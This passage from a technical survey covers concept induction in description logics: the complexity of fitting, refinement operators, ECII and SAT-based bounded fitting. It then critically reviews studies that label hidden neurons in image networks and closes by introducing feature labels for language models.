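An EL expression that fits has to reach A again after the same number of steps in every ring. This first happens after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 steps, so the shortest fit is a chain of 210 "some" constructors followed by A, with size 211. With OR, an expression can instead say that A comes up again after 2, 3, 5 or 7 steps:

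$$\exists r.\exists r.(A \sqcup \exists r.(A \sqcup \exists r.\exists r.(A \sqcup \exists r.\exists r.A))).$$

This has size 14. Adding a ring of 11 individuals raises the size to 20 with OR and to 2,311 in EL.

EL fits can be larger still. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a doubly exponential upper bound on the size of an EL fit, so trying every size up to that bound is not a practical way to prove that no fit exists.

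### Fitting with an ontology

An ontology can make a fit possible in a less expressive language. In an example from Funk and colleagues' 2019 paper, the positive examples are an author of a paper at IJCAI, an AI conference, and an author of an article in AIJ, an AI journal. The negative example is the author of a graphic novel. Without an ontology, the ALC expression "author of an IJCAI paper or an AIJ article" fits, but no EL expression does. If an ontology includes the rule that anyone who has written either kind of publication is an AI researcher, then "AI researcher" follows for both positive examples and is an EL expression that fits.

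This doesn't work in every language. Suppose we know only that someone pushes object $a$, and that $a$ and $b$ are both made of metal. No ALC expression separates $a$ from $b$, because ALC lacks inverse roles. But if the ontology states that everything anyone pushes has wheels, "has wheels" separates them, since it follows for $a$ but not for $b$. With inverse roles, "someone pushes it" separates them without the ontology. Funk and colleagues prove that in ALC with inverse roles, adding general statements never creates a fit where there was none.

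Weak separation, which Dalal and colleagues use, requires only that the expression does not follow for the negative examples, whereas strong separation requires a proof that the expression is false of them. The table gives the complexity, according to Funk and colleagues, of deciding whether a weakly separating expression exists. NExpTime is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

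| Language of the ontology | Language of the expression | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | EL | ExpTime-complete |
| EL with inverse roles | EL with inverse roles | undecidable |
| ALC | ALC | NExpTime-complete |
| ALC with inverse roles | ALC with inverse roles | NExpTime-complete |
| ALC with inverse roles and counting | ALC with inverse roles and counting | ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | EL | undecidable |

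These results differ from those for subsumption, which takes polynomial time in EL and is ExpTime-complete in EL with inverse roles. Someone who has an ALC ontology might want explanations in EL because EL expressions cannot simply list the examples with OR. With such an ontology, the fitting problem is decidable for explanations in ALC but undecidable for explanations in EL, which means that no program can both find an EL fit whenever one exists and stop on every input.

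Adding counting to ALC with inverse roles makes the problem easier. Without counting, a program that decides whether a fit exists has to check whether the recorded facts around a positive example also match the surroundings of the negative one. Several individuals may match the same individual, so there can be exponentially many ways to match them. Counting can distinguish two links from one, so individuals linked in the same way to a common neighbour have to match different individuals, which rules out most of these matches.

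*Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) corrected one of the 2019 results. It showed that for ALC with inverse roles, the problem remains NExpTime-complete when the ontology is fixed and only the data vary, a case the earlier paper had placed in a much lower complexity class. A small, unchanging ontology therefore does not guarantee that fitting will be fast as the number of annotations grows.

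Strong separation is stricter than weak separation but can be easier to decide. In ALC, deciding strong separation is ExpTime-complete. For first-order formulas with only two variables, Jung and colleagues found that weak separation is undecidable and strong separation is NExpTime-complete. In practice, strong separation needs data that record what is absent as well as what is present, which image annotations rarely do.

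Limiting the vocabulary can also make the problem harder, even though it leaves fewer expressions. *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) shows that in ALC with inverse roles, the limit raises strong separation from ExpTime-complete to 2ExpTime-complete. It raises weak separation from NExpTime-complete to 2ExpTime-complete if the expression may use new helper names. Jung and colleagues later showed that weak separation with a limited vocabulary is 3ExpTime-complete in ALC with nominals. The problem gets harder because the ontology can still connect the excluded names to the allowed ones, so a program has to work out their indirect effects.

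Limiting the size of the expression avoids much of this difficulty. Ten Cate and colleagues show that with an EL ontology, size-restricted fitting in EL is NP-complete. A program can add everything that follows from the ontology to the data, which takes polynomial time, and then search as if there were no ontology. For EL with inverse roles, a size limit makes the undecidable problem decidable, because there are finitely many expressions to try and each can be tested in finite time. In ALC without an ontology, by contrast, a size limit makes a polynomial-time problem NP-complete.

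### Refinement operators

Most programs for concept induction search from general expressions to more specific ones, without trying to decide whether a fit exists. They search using a refinement operator, which turns an expression into a set of variations. A downward operator makes expressions more specific, so it might take "contains a person" and return "contains a person who rides something" and "contains a person AND contains a bicycle". An upward operator makes expressions more general.

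A search for the riding feature could go through these steps:

1. $\top$ is true of every image.
2. $\exists \textit{contains}.\textit{Person}$ excludes images without people.
3. $\exists \textit{contains}.(\textit{Person} \sqcap \exists \textit{rides}.\top)$ excludes images in which nobody is riding.
4. $\exists \textit{contains}.(\textit{Person} \sqcap \exists \textit{rides}.\textit{Bicycle})$ excludes riders of horses and motorcycles.

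If an expression doesn't cover a positive example, neither does any more specific expression. A program searching for an exact fit can therefore discard the expression and all its specializations.

Lehmann and Hitzler, in *Foundations of Refinement Operators for Description Logics*, examined which useful properties an operator can combine:

- A complete operator can reach every more specific expression, up to logical equivalence, in some number of steps.
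- A finite operator returns finitely many variations of each expression.
- A proper operator never returns an expression equivalent to the one it started from.

They call an operator with all three properties ideal, and prove that none exists for any language that can express $\top$, $\bot$, AND, OR, "some" and "all". These languages include ALC and its extensions, and the result holds with or without NOT.

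A simplified version of their proof for ALC starts by assuming that a downward operator is ideal. Given $\top$, the operator returns a finite list of variations, none of them equivalent to $\top$. Let $m$ be larger than the nesting depth of "some" and "all" constructors in any of these variations. The operator should be able to reach the expression "no chain of $m$ $r$-links starts here" from $\top$. To do so, it must pass through some C on the list, so C must be true whenever that expression is.

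Since C is not equivalent to $\top$, it is false of some individual in some scene. We can unfold the scene into a tree that starts from this individual. C depends only on what is fewer than $m$ links away, so it remains false if we delete everything further away. The remaining tree has no chain of $m$ links, so the target is true of the individual while C is false. The operator therefore cannot reach the target and is not complete.

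EL has neither OR nor "all", so this result does not apply to it. In *Ideal Downward Refinement in the EL Description Logic*, Lehmann and Haase give an ideal operator for EL and report that it is fast enough for large knowledge bases.

For ALC, designers have to give up one of the properties. A complete and finite operator must sometimes take steps that leave the meaning unchanged, such as rewriting C as "C AND $\top$", to allow longer expressions later. A complete and proper operator avoids these steps but can return infinitely many variations, so a program has to work through them in portions. Lehmann and Hitzler used a complete and finite operator in a genetic programming system. In *Concept Learning in Description Logics Using Refinement Operators* (2010), they chose a complete and proper one for ALC with counting and built the program DL-Learner around it.

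Another option is to require only that the operator can reach every expression from $\top$, a property called weak completeness. According to *Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (2021), operators that are weakly complete, finite and proper are the most common in description logic learning.

Complete operators for ALC also tend to produce the same expression in several ways. For example, a search can add "Person" and "Cyclist" in either order. Lehmann and Hitzler show that this redundancy is unavoidable under a mild condition, so a program must either detect duplicates or test some expressions more than once.

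### CELOE and the cost of testing candidates

CELOE, a search algorithm in DL-Learner, refines an expression, scores the results by how many examples they classify correctly, and continues from promising candidates. It stops when it finds an expression that classifies every example correctly or runs out of time. The standard version calls a description logic reasoner to test each candidate.

*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) found that these calls took up most of the running time. A single run of DL-Learner to explain ADE20K images using a large ontology could take more than two hours. Explaining a network's hidden neurons requires thousands of runs.

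### ECII

Sarker and Hitzler designed a faster algorithm, called Efficient Concept Induction from Instances (ECII), that calls a reasoner only once per run. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a finite set of EL expressions, by default with up to three ANDs and three "some" constructors each, and give each one a new name in the ontology.
2. Use a reasoner to find out which names, old and new, apply to each individual in the examples.
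3. Build candidate expressions from these names, and score them using only the results of step 2.

If the ontology does not change, steps 1 and 2 serve as preparation, and most of the search happens in step 3. Testing a candidate then requires only simple operations on sets of individuals. ECII saves further time by restricting the form of the answer to

$$A \sqcap \exists R_1.\mathcal{C}_1 \sqcap \ldots \sqcap \exists R_l.\mathcal{C}_l,$$

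where each $\mathcal{C}_i$ is an OR of parts such as "vehicle AND NOT (car OR bus)". By default, each part contains up to three names, and each OR joins up to three parts.

If 100 names apply to the objects in a set of images, there are 495,100 possible parts with one name and up to two exceptions. ECII scores all of them and keeps the best 50. It then scores the 20,875 ways to combine up to three of these with OR, again keeps only the best, and combines the results for different roles. Like beam search, it can drop a part that scores poorly alone but belongs in the best expression.

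The restricted form has no "all" and allows no NOT in front of "some", so it cannot express "every person wears a helmet". Each example can also contain only an individual, its labels, and other individuals one link away with their labels. An image and the objects in it meet this condition, but a person who rides a bicycle within an image does not, unless someone adds a direct relation between the image and the bicycle.

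Scoring without a reasoner can give the wrong result. ECII counts "NOT car" as true wherever "car" did not follow in step 2, which is a closed-world reading. It also cannot draw conclusions from "cyclist or motorcyclist" if neither label follows by itself. Sarker and Hitzler therefore report both ECII's own estimate of its accuracy and the share of examples that its expressions classify correctly according to a full reasoner. The table shows the accuracy according to the full reasoner. The number of axioms (logical statements in the ontology) indicates the size of each task.

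| Task | Axioms | DL-Learner, seconds | ECII, seconds | DL-Learner, accuracy | ECII, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinyang family | 157 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Trains | 273 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forte family | 341 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| Poker | 1,368 | 0.066 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 0.1 | 5.47 | 1.000 | 0.785 |
| ADE20K I | 4,714 | 577.3 | 1.966 | 0.926 | 0.416 |
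| ADE20K II | 7,300 | 983.4 | 20.8 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
| ADE20K III | 12,193 | 4,500 | 51 | 0.375 | 0.937 |
| ADE20K IV | 47,468 | 4,500 | 116 | 0.375 | unknown |

On most of the small tasks, DL-Learner was faster than ECII and at least as accurate, because it quickly found a perfect expression and stopped. On the four image tasks, ECII was about 40 to 290 times faster. Sarker and Hitzler stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes on the two largest of these. Its best answer by then was "contains something", which is true of every image, so its accuracy equals the share of positive examples. ECII found useful expressions for ADE20K III in under a minute. The ADE20K IV ontology was too large to check ECII's answers with a reasoner.

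ECII is faster than DL-Learner, but it was much less accurate on the two smaller image tasks. Its own accuracy estimates were also too high. On ADE20K I, it estimated 0.744, while a full reasoner gave 0.416. On Moral Reasoner, it estimated 1.000, but its expressions were right for only 78.5% of examples. One of them was "NOT plan known OR NOT careful OR guilty", when "guilty" alone would have classified every example correctly. Sarker and Hitzler attribute this to the many ORs in that ontology. They suggest checking a few of ECII's best expressions with a reasoner before choosing one.

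DL-Learner also has a fast mode that approximates the reasoner. Sarker and Hitzler gave this mode the same running time as ECII and compared approximate accuracies. ECII did better on all four image tasks, for example 0.930 against 0.375 on ADE20K III, but worse on both family tasks. The restricted form of ECII's expressions therefore seems to help on the image tasks, beyond the time saved by calling the reasoner less.

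### Bounded fitting with a SAT solver

Bounded fitting looks for an expression of size 1, then size 2, and so on, until it finds one that fits. It eventually finds a shortest fit if any fit exists, and this shortness also leads to guarantees about unseen examples. The basic method never stops when there is no fit, but for ALC without an ontology we can first test in polynomial time whether one exists.

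The problem to solve at each size is NP-complete. Funk and colleagues translate it into a Boolean formula and give this to a SAT solver. The formula has a solution exactly when some ALC expression of that size fits the examples, and the program can read the expression off the solution.

The translation treats an expression as a tree with up to $k$ numbered nodes. For $\forall r.(A \sqcup B)$, node 1 is "all $r$", node 2 is OR, and nodes 3 and 4 are A and B. The formula has three kinds of variables:

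- $x_{i,v}$ is true if node $i$ has the label $v$, which can be a name or a constructor.
- $y_{1,i,j}$ is true if node $j$ is the only node directly below node $i$, and $y_{2,i,j}$ is true if nodes $j$ and $j+1$ are both directly below it.
- $z_{i,a}$ is true if the part of the expression starting at node $i$ is true of individual $a$.

In the example, $x_{1,\forall r}$, $y_{1,1,2}$, $x_{2,\sqcup}$, $y_{2,2,3}$, $x_{3,A}$ and $x_{4,B}$ are true. One group of clauses ensures that the variables describe a proper expression, for instance by requiring two nodes below every AND. Another makes the $z$ variables follow the meaning of the constructors. If node $i$ is an AND of nodes $j$ and $j+1$, then $z_{i,a}$ must be true exactly when $z_{j,a}$ and $z_{j+1,a}$ both are. Finally, $z_{1,a}$ must be true for each positive example $a$ and false for each negative one.

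For an expression of size $k$, data of size $n$ and a vocabulary $\Sigma$, the formula has $O(k^2 + k|\Sigma| + kn)$ variables and $O(nk^3|\Sigma|)$ clauses. Doubling the data roughly doubles the bound on the number of clauses, while doubling the size of the expression multiplies it by eight. These bounds apply only to the size of the formula, and the time a SAT solver needs can still grow exponentially.

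The formula can be large even for short expressions. Carcinogenesis, a dataset of chemical compounds, has 19,221 individuals and 133 concept names. The basic translation needs one clause for each combination of node, individual and name. For $k = 4$, this is 4 × 19,221 × 133, or more than 10 million clauses.

Many individuals have the same labels, however. Funk and colleagues call the set of labels that apply to an individual its type, and Carcinogenesis has only 105 types. They add variables that record whether the name at a node belongs to a given type. The clauses then connect names with types and types with individuals, instead of connecting every name with every individual. The new number is

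$$4 \times 105 \times 133 + 4 \times 19{,}221 \times 2 = 209{,}628,$$

or about one forty-ninth of the original. This saving applies to the clauses for concept names, which make up most of the basic translation. It would be smaller for data in which nearly every individual has its own combination of labels.

The same expression can also appear in the formula several times, with its nodes in different orders. For example, $\exists r.A \sqcap \forall s.B$ has four versions. When no expression of the current size fits, the solver may have to rule out each version separately. Funk and colleagues add clauses that allow only one ordering for each tree shape. They list only shapes with up to ten nodes and apply these to the top part of larger expressions, because large trees have too many shapes to list.

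### Runtimes on known expressions

To compare programs, Funk and colleagues wrote 70 ALC expressions and used them to select positive and negative examples from YAGO, a large knowledge base. The programs then had to find an expression that fitted the examples. Selecting the examples this way guaranteed that every task had an exact fit. For the 25 tasks about languages, the improved translation found fits about twice as fast as the basic one. Funk and colleagues think grouping by type explains most of this gain.

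The other 45 tasks were about family relations and required following several links, as in "has a child who has both a daughter and a son". Funk and colleagues compared their SAT-based program with CELOE, EvoLearner and SParCEL, which searches in parallel, and restricted all of them to ALC. The SAT-based program found exact fits faster than CELOE and EvoLearner. SParCEL solved more tasks when time was short, but it failed to find an exact fit for five of the 45. The SAT-based program eventually solved all 45, though some took longer.

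The tasks suit a method that looks for short, exact answers, because a person had already written an expression that fits each one. Activations of real features are noisier, and there may be no reasonably short expression that fits all of them. Funk and colleagues therefore added an approximate version. For each expression size, it uses the solver to find an expression that is right for at least $m$ examples, and raises $m$ until the solver finds none, before moving to the next size. Users can stop it at any time and take the best expression so far.

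The same approach works for EL. Ten Cate and colleagues built SPELL, a program that accepts EL ontologies with some statements about roles. It was almost always much faster than DL-Learner's algorithm for EL. SPELL's running time depended most on the size of the expression to be found, which suggests that it will do best on features with a short explanation.

Bounded fitting for ALC does not use an ontology, and Funk and colleagues leave that extension for future work. Their program also does not support counting, inverse roles or numerical data. Anyone using it with a concept hierarchy has to add the missing labels beforehand.

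### Evolutionary and neural methods

EvoLearner uses an evolutionary algorithm, which maintains a collection of expressions, changes parts of them or exchanges parts between them, and keeps those that classify the most examples correctly. Exchanging parts can produce a long expression in one step, whereas a refinement operator might need many steps through expressions that score poorly. However, an evolutionary algorithm is not guaranteed to find an expression that fits the examples, or to find the shortest one that does.

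Neural synthesis, the approach of *Neural Class Expression Synthesis*, replaces the search with a neural network. Researchers train the network on many expressions paired with matching examples, and it then outputs an expression directly for new examples. The expression may not fit, but evaluating it on the examples easily detects this. If the network fails to find a fitting expression, one may still exist.

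Funk and colleagues left two neural programs, NCES2 and DRILL, out of their comparison because both need training in advance for each dataset, which makes their running times hard to compare with those of other programs. When explaining a single feature, this training could easily take longer than the search it replaces. The training time would matter less when explaining a whole network, because researchers usually test thousands of features on the same probing dataset and would need to train the program only once.

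## Description logic labels for hidden neurons

Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and their colleagues have used ECII and CELOE to explain thousands of features in trained image networks. They published the main version of their method in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). They trained a ResNet50V2 on 6,187 images from ADE20K to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers, and it classified 86% of validation images correctly. They studied the 64 neurons of a layer near the output, each of which produces one number per image.

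### From activations to labels

The method has five steps:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and record the activation of each neuron.
2. For each neuron, take the images that reach at least 80% of its maximum activation as positive examples and those at or below 20% as negative examples. Leave out the rest.
3. Link each image to the objects that annotators recorded in it, and match the names of these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
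4. Run ECII on the examples and the hierarchy, and take the highest-ranked expression as the neuron's label.
5. Search Google Images for the label and check whether the neuron fires on the results.

Neuron 1, for example, had a maximum activation of 10.90. Its positive examples were the images with an activation of at least 8.72, and its negative examples were those with at most 2.18. ECII returned the label "crosswalk". Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired, so the method produced 50 labels. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) explain that they used ECII because DL-Learner does not scale to such a large hierarchy.

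Far fewer than two million classes could appear in a label, because a useful class has to apply to some annotated object. The annotations listed objects but not scenes, and a bathtub is not a kind of bathroom. ECII therefore could not infer that an image showed a bathroom, although the network had learned to recognise bathrooms.

ECII ranked expressions by coverage, which is the share of positive and negative examples that an expression classifies correctly. Coverage can be high for a useless expression when most examples are negative. All 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96. The label for neuron 60, "paper towels AND jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but the neuron fired on none of the new images retrieved for that label.

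### Which constructors the labels used

Of the 50 labels, 17 are single classes, such as "skyscraper", and 33 join two classes with AND, such as "mountain AND bushes". None contains OR, NOT, "all" or a number. An earlier version of the study, from January 2023, lists the 50 highest-ranked expressions for one neuron. Half have the form $\exists \textit{imageContains}.A$ and the other half have the form $\exists \textit{imageContains}.(A \sqcap B)$.

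Sarker and Hitzler designed ECII to produce more complex expressions than these, including some with OR and NOT. But the data recorded only which objects each image contains, not how the objects relate to each other. The quantifier "some" could therefore only connect an image to an object in it, so "contains a table" means the same as labelling the whole image "table". A search over Boolean formulas could have returned all 50 labels, none of which could distinguish a person riding a bicycle from a person standing beside one.

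The printed expressions also differ from the claims that the researchers tested. Read literally, $\exists \textit{imageContains}.(\textit{Table} \sqcap \textit{Bed})$ requires a single object that is both a table and a bed. Dalal and colleagues interpret it as an image that contains a table and a bed, which would be

$$\exists \textit{imageContains}.\textit{Table} \sqcap \exists \textit{imageContains}.\textit{Bed}.$$

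In the later versions, they tested labels of this kind by searching for images with both keywords.

In these experiments, description logic mainly contributes a class hierarchy, which can supply names that annotators did not use. The hierarchy can also make labels redundant. If it lists skyscrapers as a kind of edifice, the label "edifice AND skyscraper" means the same as "skyscraper". Image searches add another problem. According to the January 2023 version, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

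### Tests on new images

To test the label "crosswalk", Dalal and colleagues retrieved 233 images and set 47 aside. Neuron 1 fired on 165 of the other 186 (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the images retrieved for other labels. They called a label confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of its images. Twenty of the 50 labels met this threshold, of which eight were single classes and twelve were conjunctions.

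A Mann–Whitney U test on the held-out images then checked whether images with each label ranked higher by activation than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the 5% level. The exception was "building", whose neuron fired on 81% of building images and 73% of the others.

The threshold for counting a neuron as firing is not entirely clear. Dalal and colleagues (2023) state that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images reached 80% of the neuron's maximum, or 8.72, but this is inconsistent with the median activation of 4.13 they give for the same images. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the experiments, lists the same percentages for the first 186 images under any activation above zero, which fits the median.

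If so, the test was much weaker than the 80% threshold suggests. ECII looked for what separates very high activations from low ones, whereas the test counted any activation at all. A typical crosswalk image activates neuron 1 at about 4, in the middle range that the researchers left out when they ran ECII.

Many neurons with confirmed labels also fired on unrelated images. The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) fired on 96% of images with that label and 85% of images without it. At a threshold of 40% of its maximum activation, it fired on only 20% of images without the label, but Dalal and colleagues do not report how many images with the label it would then miss. For neuron 1, the same threshold would be 4.36. This reduces false alarms from 28% to 1.5%, but more than half of the 47 crosswalk test images fall below it.

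Dalal and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as an error margin. For the neuron labelled "buffet", they suggest that an activation above 20% of the maximum wrongly indicates a buffet at most about 12.4% of the time. However, 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron, and the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet, the neuron would give more than 120 false alarms and at most 10 correct detections, so over 90% of its detections would be wrong.

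False alarm rates also varied between datasets. The researchers asked people to add missing labels to 1,050 ADE20K images and measured the rates again. At the 40% threshold, the rate for "crosswalk" was 9.8%, compared with 1.5% on images from Google. For "building AND dome", it fell from 14.6% to 0.9%.

A group of neurons can be more specific than any one of them. One skyscraper neuron fired on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. Requiring four such neurons to fire together reduced these figures to 81% and 13%. The network therefore seems to spread its information about skyscrapers over several neurons, which limits how accurate a label for a single neuron can be.

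Dalal and colleagues do not report correcting the label tests for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a label would need a p-value below 0.0025. At that threshold, 17 labels would still pass, but "slope" (p = 0.0209) and "footboard AND chain" (p = 0.0049) would not.

### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues labelled the same neurons with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations and uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to choose the best label from 20,000 common English words. For the other method, they gave GPT-4, a language model, lists of the objects in positive and negative images and asked what set the positive images apart. They tested all three sets of labels on images from Google.

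| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Passed the Mann–Whitney test | Different labels among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECII | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

The last column comes from counting the labels in the published results. Dalal and colleagues report 19, 5 and 12. Their figure for GPT-4 appears to leave out "living room" and "urban street scene", each of which failed for one neuron but passed for others.

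GPT-4 labelled the most neurons successfully, while ECII produced the greatest variety of labels. Dalal and colleagues emphasise variety and conclude that concept induction performed best. Variety is useful if the neurons differ, but a method can also produce it by giving different names to neurons that respond to the same scene. GPT-4 mostly named scenes, whereas ECII had to describe them by the objects in them.

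For neuron 3, ECII's top label was "night table" and its second was "pillow", while CLIP-Dissect's label was "dresser" and GPT-4's was "bedroom". All four labels were confirmed, with the neuron firing on 90% to 98% of the images for each. Bedrooms usually contain all three objects, so "bedroom" may be the better description, but these tests cannot establish that without, for instance, pictures of pillows outside bedrooms.

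In other cases, ECII's label appears more specific. For neuron 41, ECII returned "open fireplace AND coffee table". The neuron fired on 89% of images with this label and 16% of the others. With GPT-4's label, "living room", it fired on 95% and 42%. The comparison is approximate because each method's "other" images came from its own set of labels.

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognise each concept from the activations of all 64 neurons. A linear classifier averaged 91.5% accuracy on ECII's 69 concepts, 91.6% on CLIP-Dissect's 22 and 87.6% on GPT-4's 21. ECII's average rises to 96.0% if only its best 22 concepts are counted, but CLIP-Dissect's 22 were not selected this way. The experiment measures what the whole layer represents, so it provides no evidence that a label is right for a particular neuron.

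Another argument for ECII is that people can follow how it reached a label, which is not possible with CLIP or GPT-4. This makes it easier to trace a bad label to a gap in the hierarchy, for example, but transparent steps can still produce a wrong label. ECII also depends on object annotations, as did the GPT-4 method. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how well current language models would do.

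### Which explanations people prefer

Two experiments, neither involving neurons, compared lists of concepts from ECII with lists that people wrote. Participants saw two groups of eight images from different kinds of scene, such as a bakery and an apartment building, along with two lists of seven concepts. They chose the list that better described how the groups differed.

In the first experiment, by Widmer and colleagues, participants preferred the human lists to ECII's in 87% of cases, but found ECII's more meaningful than lists from a partly random process. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the random process. They used 45 pairs of image groups and analysed the answers of 265 participants, after excluding people who had failed more than one attention check. Dalal and colleagues report the results:

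| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human or ECII | Human | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | Human | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4 did better than ECII on 31 of the 45 pairs and worse on 12, with two ties. For the bakery, participants preferred GPT-4's list to the human one, while ECII listed only objects. GPT-4 did badly when it added unrelated ideas. It listed "public transport" for a beauty salon, perhaps because the object tags included "tramcar" alongside "swivel chair".

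The human authors had an advantage because they saw the images, whereas ECII and GPT-4 received only the names of objects. The results are evidence that people find general descriptions of a scene more helpful than lists of objects. The study did not test whether people can understand expressions with AND or "some", because the participants only saw lists of words. A label that people prefer could also misdescribe what a neuron detects.

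### CELOE and numerical image properties

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used CELOE on a much larger scale. They studied networks that classify crops, weeds, plant diseases and flowers. In earlier work, such networks had often done better than chance on small patches that showed mostly background. On the WeedCrop dataset, the networks classified 91% of 20 × 20 pixel patches correctly, where chance is 50%. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of the patches activate the networks' channels.

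The study used five datasets, four types of network, three depths in each network and five patch positions. For each layer, it used 50 channels whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence, and averaged each channel over its grid to get one number per patch.

Instead of object names, the vocabulary consisted of measurements. Dalal and colleagues calculated 338 numbers for each patch, grouped into 13 families, such as edges, textures and shapes. They divided the range of each number into intervals and made each interval a class. For example, a patch with a value of 0.1225 for one texture measurement satisfies

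$$\exists \textit{hasGaborFilters\_Bin2}.[0.105, 0.150].$$

Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. The relation in this expression links the patch to its value for one such filter.

These expressions contain relations, but each patch has exactly one value for each measurement, so "some" and "all" mean the same thing and a plain label such as "Gabor value 2 is between 0.105 and 0.150" would work equally well. CELOE also worked with one family at a time, so it could not combine an edge property with a texture property. Dalal and colleagues do not print any of the expressions CELOE found, so we cannot tell which constructors they contain.

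Each run had 60 seconds. The positive examples were again patches that reached 80% of the maximum activation, and the negative examples were those at or below 20%, but this time patches with an activation of zero were also left out. The researchers used 70% of the patches to find expressions and the other 30% to test them. Most cases dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
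| Combinations of a channel and a family | 105,000 |
| CELOE returned an expression | 77,027 |
| The expression specified intervals that a program could check | 60,941 |
| The researchers completed a test on held-out patches | 48,013 |
| Activations were significantly higher when the expression was true | 22,332 |
| The difference was also large enough | 13,164 |

The last stage used Cliff's delta and required a value of at least 0.33. If we randomly pick one patch that satisfies the expression and one that does not, Cliff's delta is the probability that the first has the higher activation minus the probability that it has the lower one. The 13,164 validated cases are 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all cases.

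### Problems with the agricultural study

On average, 40.2% of tested cases passed at middle layers, 26.9% at later ones and 12.0% at the deepest. Part of this decline comes from the choice of measurements. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to choose which families to test at each layer, based on what is known about image networks. As a result, edges and Gabor filters, which had the highest pass rates (64.5% and 60.9%), were tested only at middle layers, and object statistics, with a pass rate of 8.5%, only at the deepest.

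Families tested at all three depths give a fairer comparison. For Tamura features, which measure texture properties such as coarseness and contrast, the pass rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then to 33.6%. For Chebyshev features, it fell from 54.4% to 18.0%. The decline is therefore probably real, but less steep for some families than the overall figures suggest. The result also covers only the properties in this vocabulary, and deeper channels may respond to objects or other patterns that these measurements do not capture.

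Zernike moments, a family of shape measurements, produced no usable results. In all 7,759 Zernike runs where CELOE returned an expression, it was "Thing", the OWL name for $\top$, which is true of every patch. These make up nearly half of the 16,086 expressions that the researchers excluded before testing.

Dalal and colleagues give no reason for this. CELOE starts its search from $\top$, and Zernike moments are the largest family, with 72 measurements, so 60 seconds may not have been enough to find anything better. An error in the data could have the same effect. The researchers never tested a shape expression from this family, so the result is not evidence that the channels ignore shape.

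The held-out patches also influenced the vocabulary, because the researchers set the limits of the intervals using the lowest and highest values among all patches. This probably had a small effect, since the limits do not depend on activations. But a single extreme value in a held-out patch could widen the intervals, and patches from a new source might fall outside them. Leaving out activations between 20% and 80% affected only the search, because the final test included all held-out patches.

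With 48,013 tests, false positives matter more than in the study of 64 neurons. If no expression were related to its channel, about 2,400 tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. There were 22,332 significant results, more than nine times as many, so chance cannot explain most of them, but it could explain many individual ones. Dalal and colleagues do not report a correction for multiple testing.

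Requiring a large difference removes some false positives, but it does little when few patches satisfy an expression. The researchers ran the test if at least three patches satisfied the expression and at least three did not. With a group of three, almost any significant difference also has a Cliff's delta above 0.33. In WeedCrop, requiring a large difference removed only one of 1,642 significant cases.

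The pass rates did not rise or fall consistently with the networks' reliance on background. Sugarcane had the highest rate, 40.5%, although its networks were only moderately better than chance on patches. The earlier work had classed cassava's reliance on background as high, but cassava had the lowest rate, 19.2%. Even a validated expression shows only that a channel tends to be more active when a property is present. To find out whether the network uses that property to classify plants, researchers would have to change it in the image and see whether the prediction changes.

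## Languages for features of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a separate activation for each feature at every token. In GPT-style models, that activation can depend on the current token and all earlier ones. The labels that Mu and Andreas used for sentences record only which words occur, so no formula over them can distinguish "the dog chased the man" from "the man chased the dog". Features of real language models depend on several properties of a sequence:

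- Order: one feature fires on "then" if "If" came earlier.
- Adjacency: one fires when "p.m." directly follows a time.
- Repetition: one fires when a series of tokens occurs for the second time, whatever the tokens are.
- Absence: one fires at the end of a web address unless "twitter" has appeared.
- Counting: one tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

A description logic could cover some of this if we treated tokens as individuals and "preceded by" as a role. $\textit{Then} \sqcap \exists \textit{precededBy}.\textit{If}$ would describe the first feature, and NOT would express absence. In practice, researchers have used free text or designed new languages for sequences.

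### Free-text labels

Most of this work explains directions learned by sparse autoencoders, because single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label such a feature. Researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature is highly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the answer, they have a language model mark which texts match it, then compare these marks with the feature's activations.

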